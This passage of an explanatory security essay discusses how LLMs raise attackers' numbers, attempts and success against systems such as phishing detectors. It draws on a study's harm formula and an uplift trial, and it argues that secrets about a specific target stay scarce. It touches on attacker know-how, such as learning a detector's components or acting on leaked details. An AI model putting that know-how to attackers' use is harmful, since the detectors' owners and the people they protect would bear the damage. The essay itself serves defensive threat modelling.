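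They modelled nine types of attack, by attackers at different levels on a scale that runs from amateurs to the best-resourced state institutions. For each type, they estimated yearly harm from four factors:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can increase any of the four factors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes €10,000 of damage. The total damage is €100,000 a year. If AI raised every factor by half, the total would be about €506,000, or roughly five times as high.

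Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. They found no consistent difference in how much it helped low-level and high-level attackers. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

These figures are estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated values for one of the nine types of attack. LLMs simulating experts produced estimates for all nine, and one human expert checked those for implausible values. The LLM estimates often showed much smaller increases in the numbers of attackers and attempts than the human experts' estimates did. The authors advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Still, the study does not support the idea that AI mainly turns beginners into dangerous attackers.

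The formula also shows that assuming an expert attacker leaves out how many people can attack. If AI lets ten times as many people attempt an attack that experts could already carry out, the best attack on the phishing detector is no better than before, and a test against an expert gives the same result. But the owner will see far more attacks and need more analysts for the uncertain cases, and a detector that misses one good attack in a thousand will miss ten times as many as before.

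### What remains scarce

In the earlier model of guessing, the expert's advantage over the novice was a better order in which to try a detector's five possible weak points. If an LLM gave the novice that order, the novice's chance of success on the first try would rise from 20% to 60%, the same as the expert's. Only knowledge of the particular detector could remove the remaining 40% chance of failure. An LLM may have learned from public research that phishing detectors often check logos, but it cannot supply the list of logos a private detector recognises unless that information has leaked.

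An LLM can, however, make more attackers aware of a system's components. Under the component-by-component rule, a phisher who knows only that browsers block listed pages counts as an expert only in domain names and web hosting. That phisher can now ask an LLM how companies find pages to list, and may get a good account of HTML parsers, logo recognisers and human analysts. It is therefore less realistic than before to assume that attackers haven't heard of a common type of component. It is still reasonable to assume that they don't know about an unusual check that the owner has never described in public.

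Advice from an LLM may be easier for the detector's owner to predict than advice from a hired expert, because many attackers use the same few LLMs and may get similar suggestions, which the owner can ask for too. If the owner protects the most obvious weak points first, attackers who try the LLM's suggestions in order could do worse than those who guess at random. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, and an attacker could ask for less obvious ideas, but a tester could check for it with little effort.

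LLMs also seem likely to replace expertise more fully in some fields than others. A phisher can open an altered page in a browser and see at once whether it still looks right, and an LLM that can run code can often detect its own errors. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to carry out the instructions by hand, judge by eye whether their cells were healthy, and wait for results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

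The expert assumption is therefore becoming a fair description of what an ordinary attacker knows about well-documented digital subjects such as HTML. It is much less accurate for laboratory work, and it was never meant to describe what attackers know about a particular target. An LLM could explain to a nurse how a hospital detects improper access to patient records, but it couldn't supply the thousands of log entries that the published attack required.

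Easy access to expertise may even make secrets about a system more valuable. For example, a leaked document saying that a detector ignores a page's scripts used to be of little help to someone who couldn't write a script. Now that person can have an LLM write one and act on the leak the day they read it.
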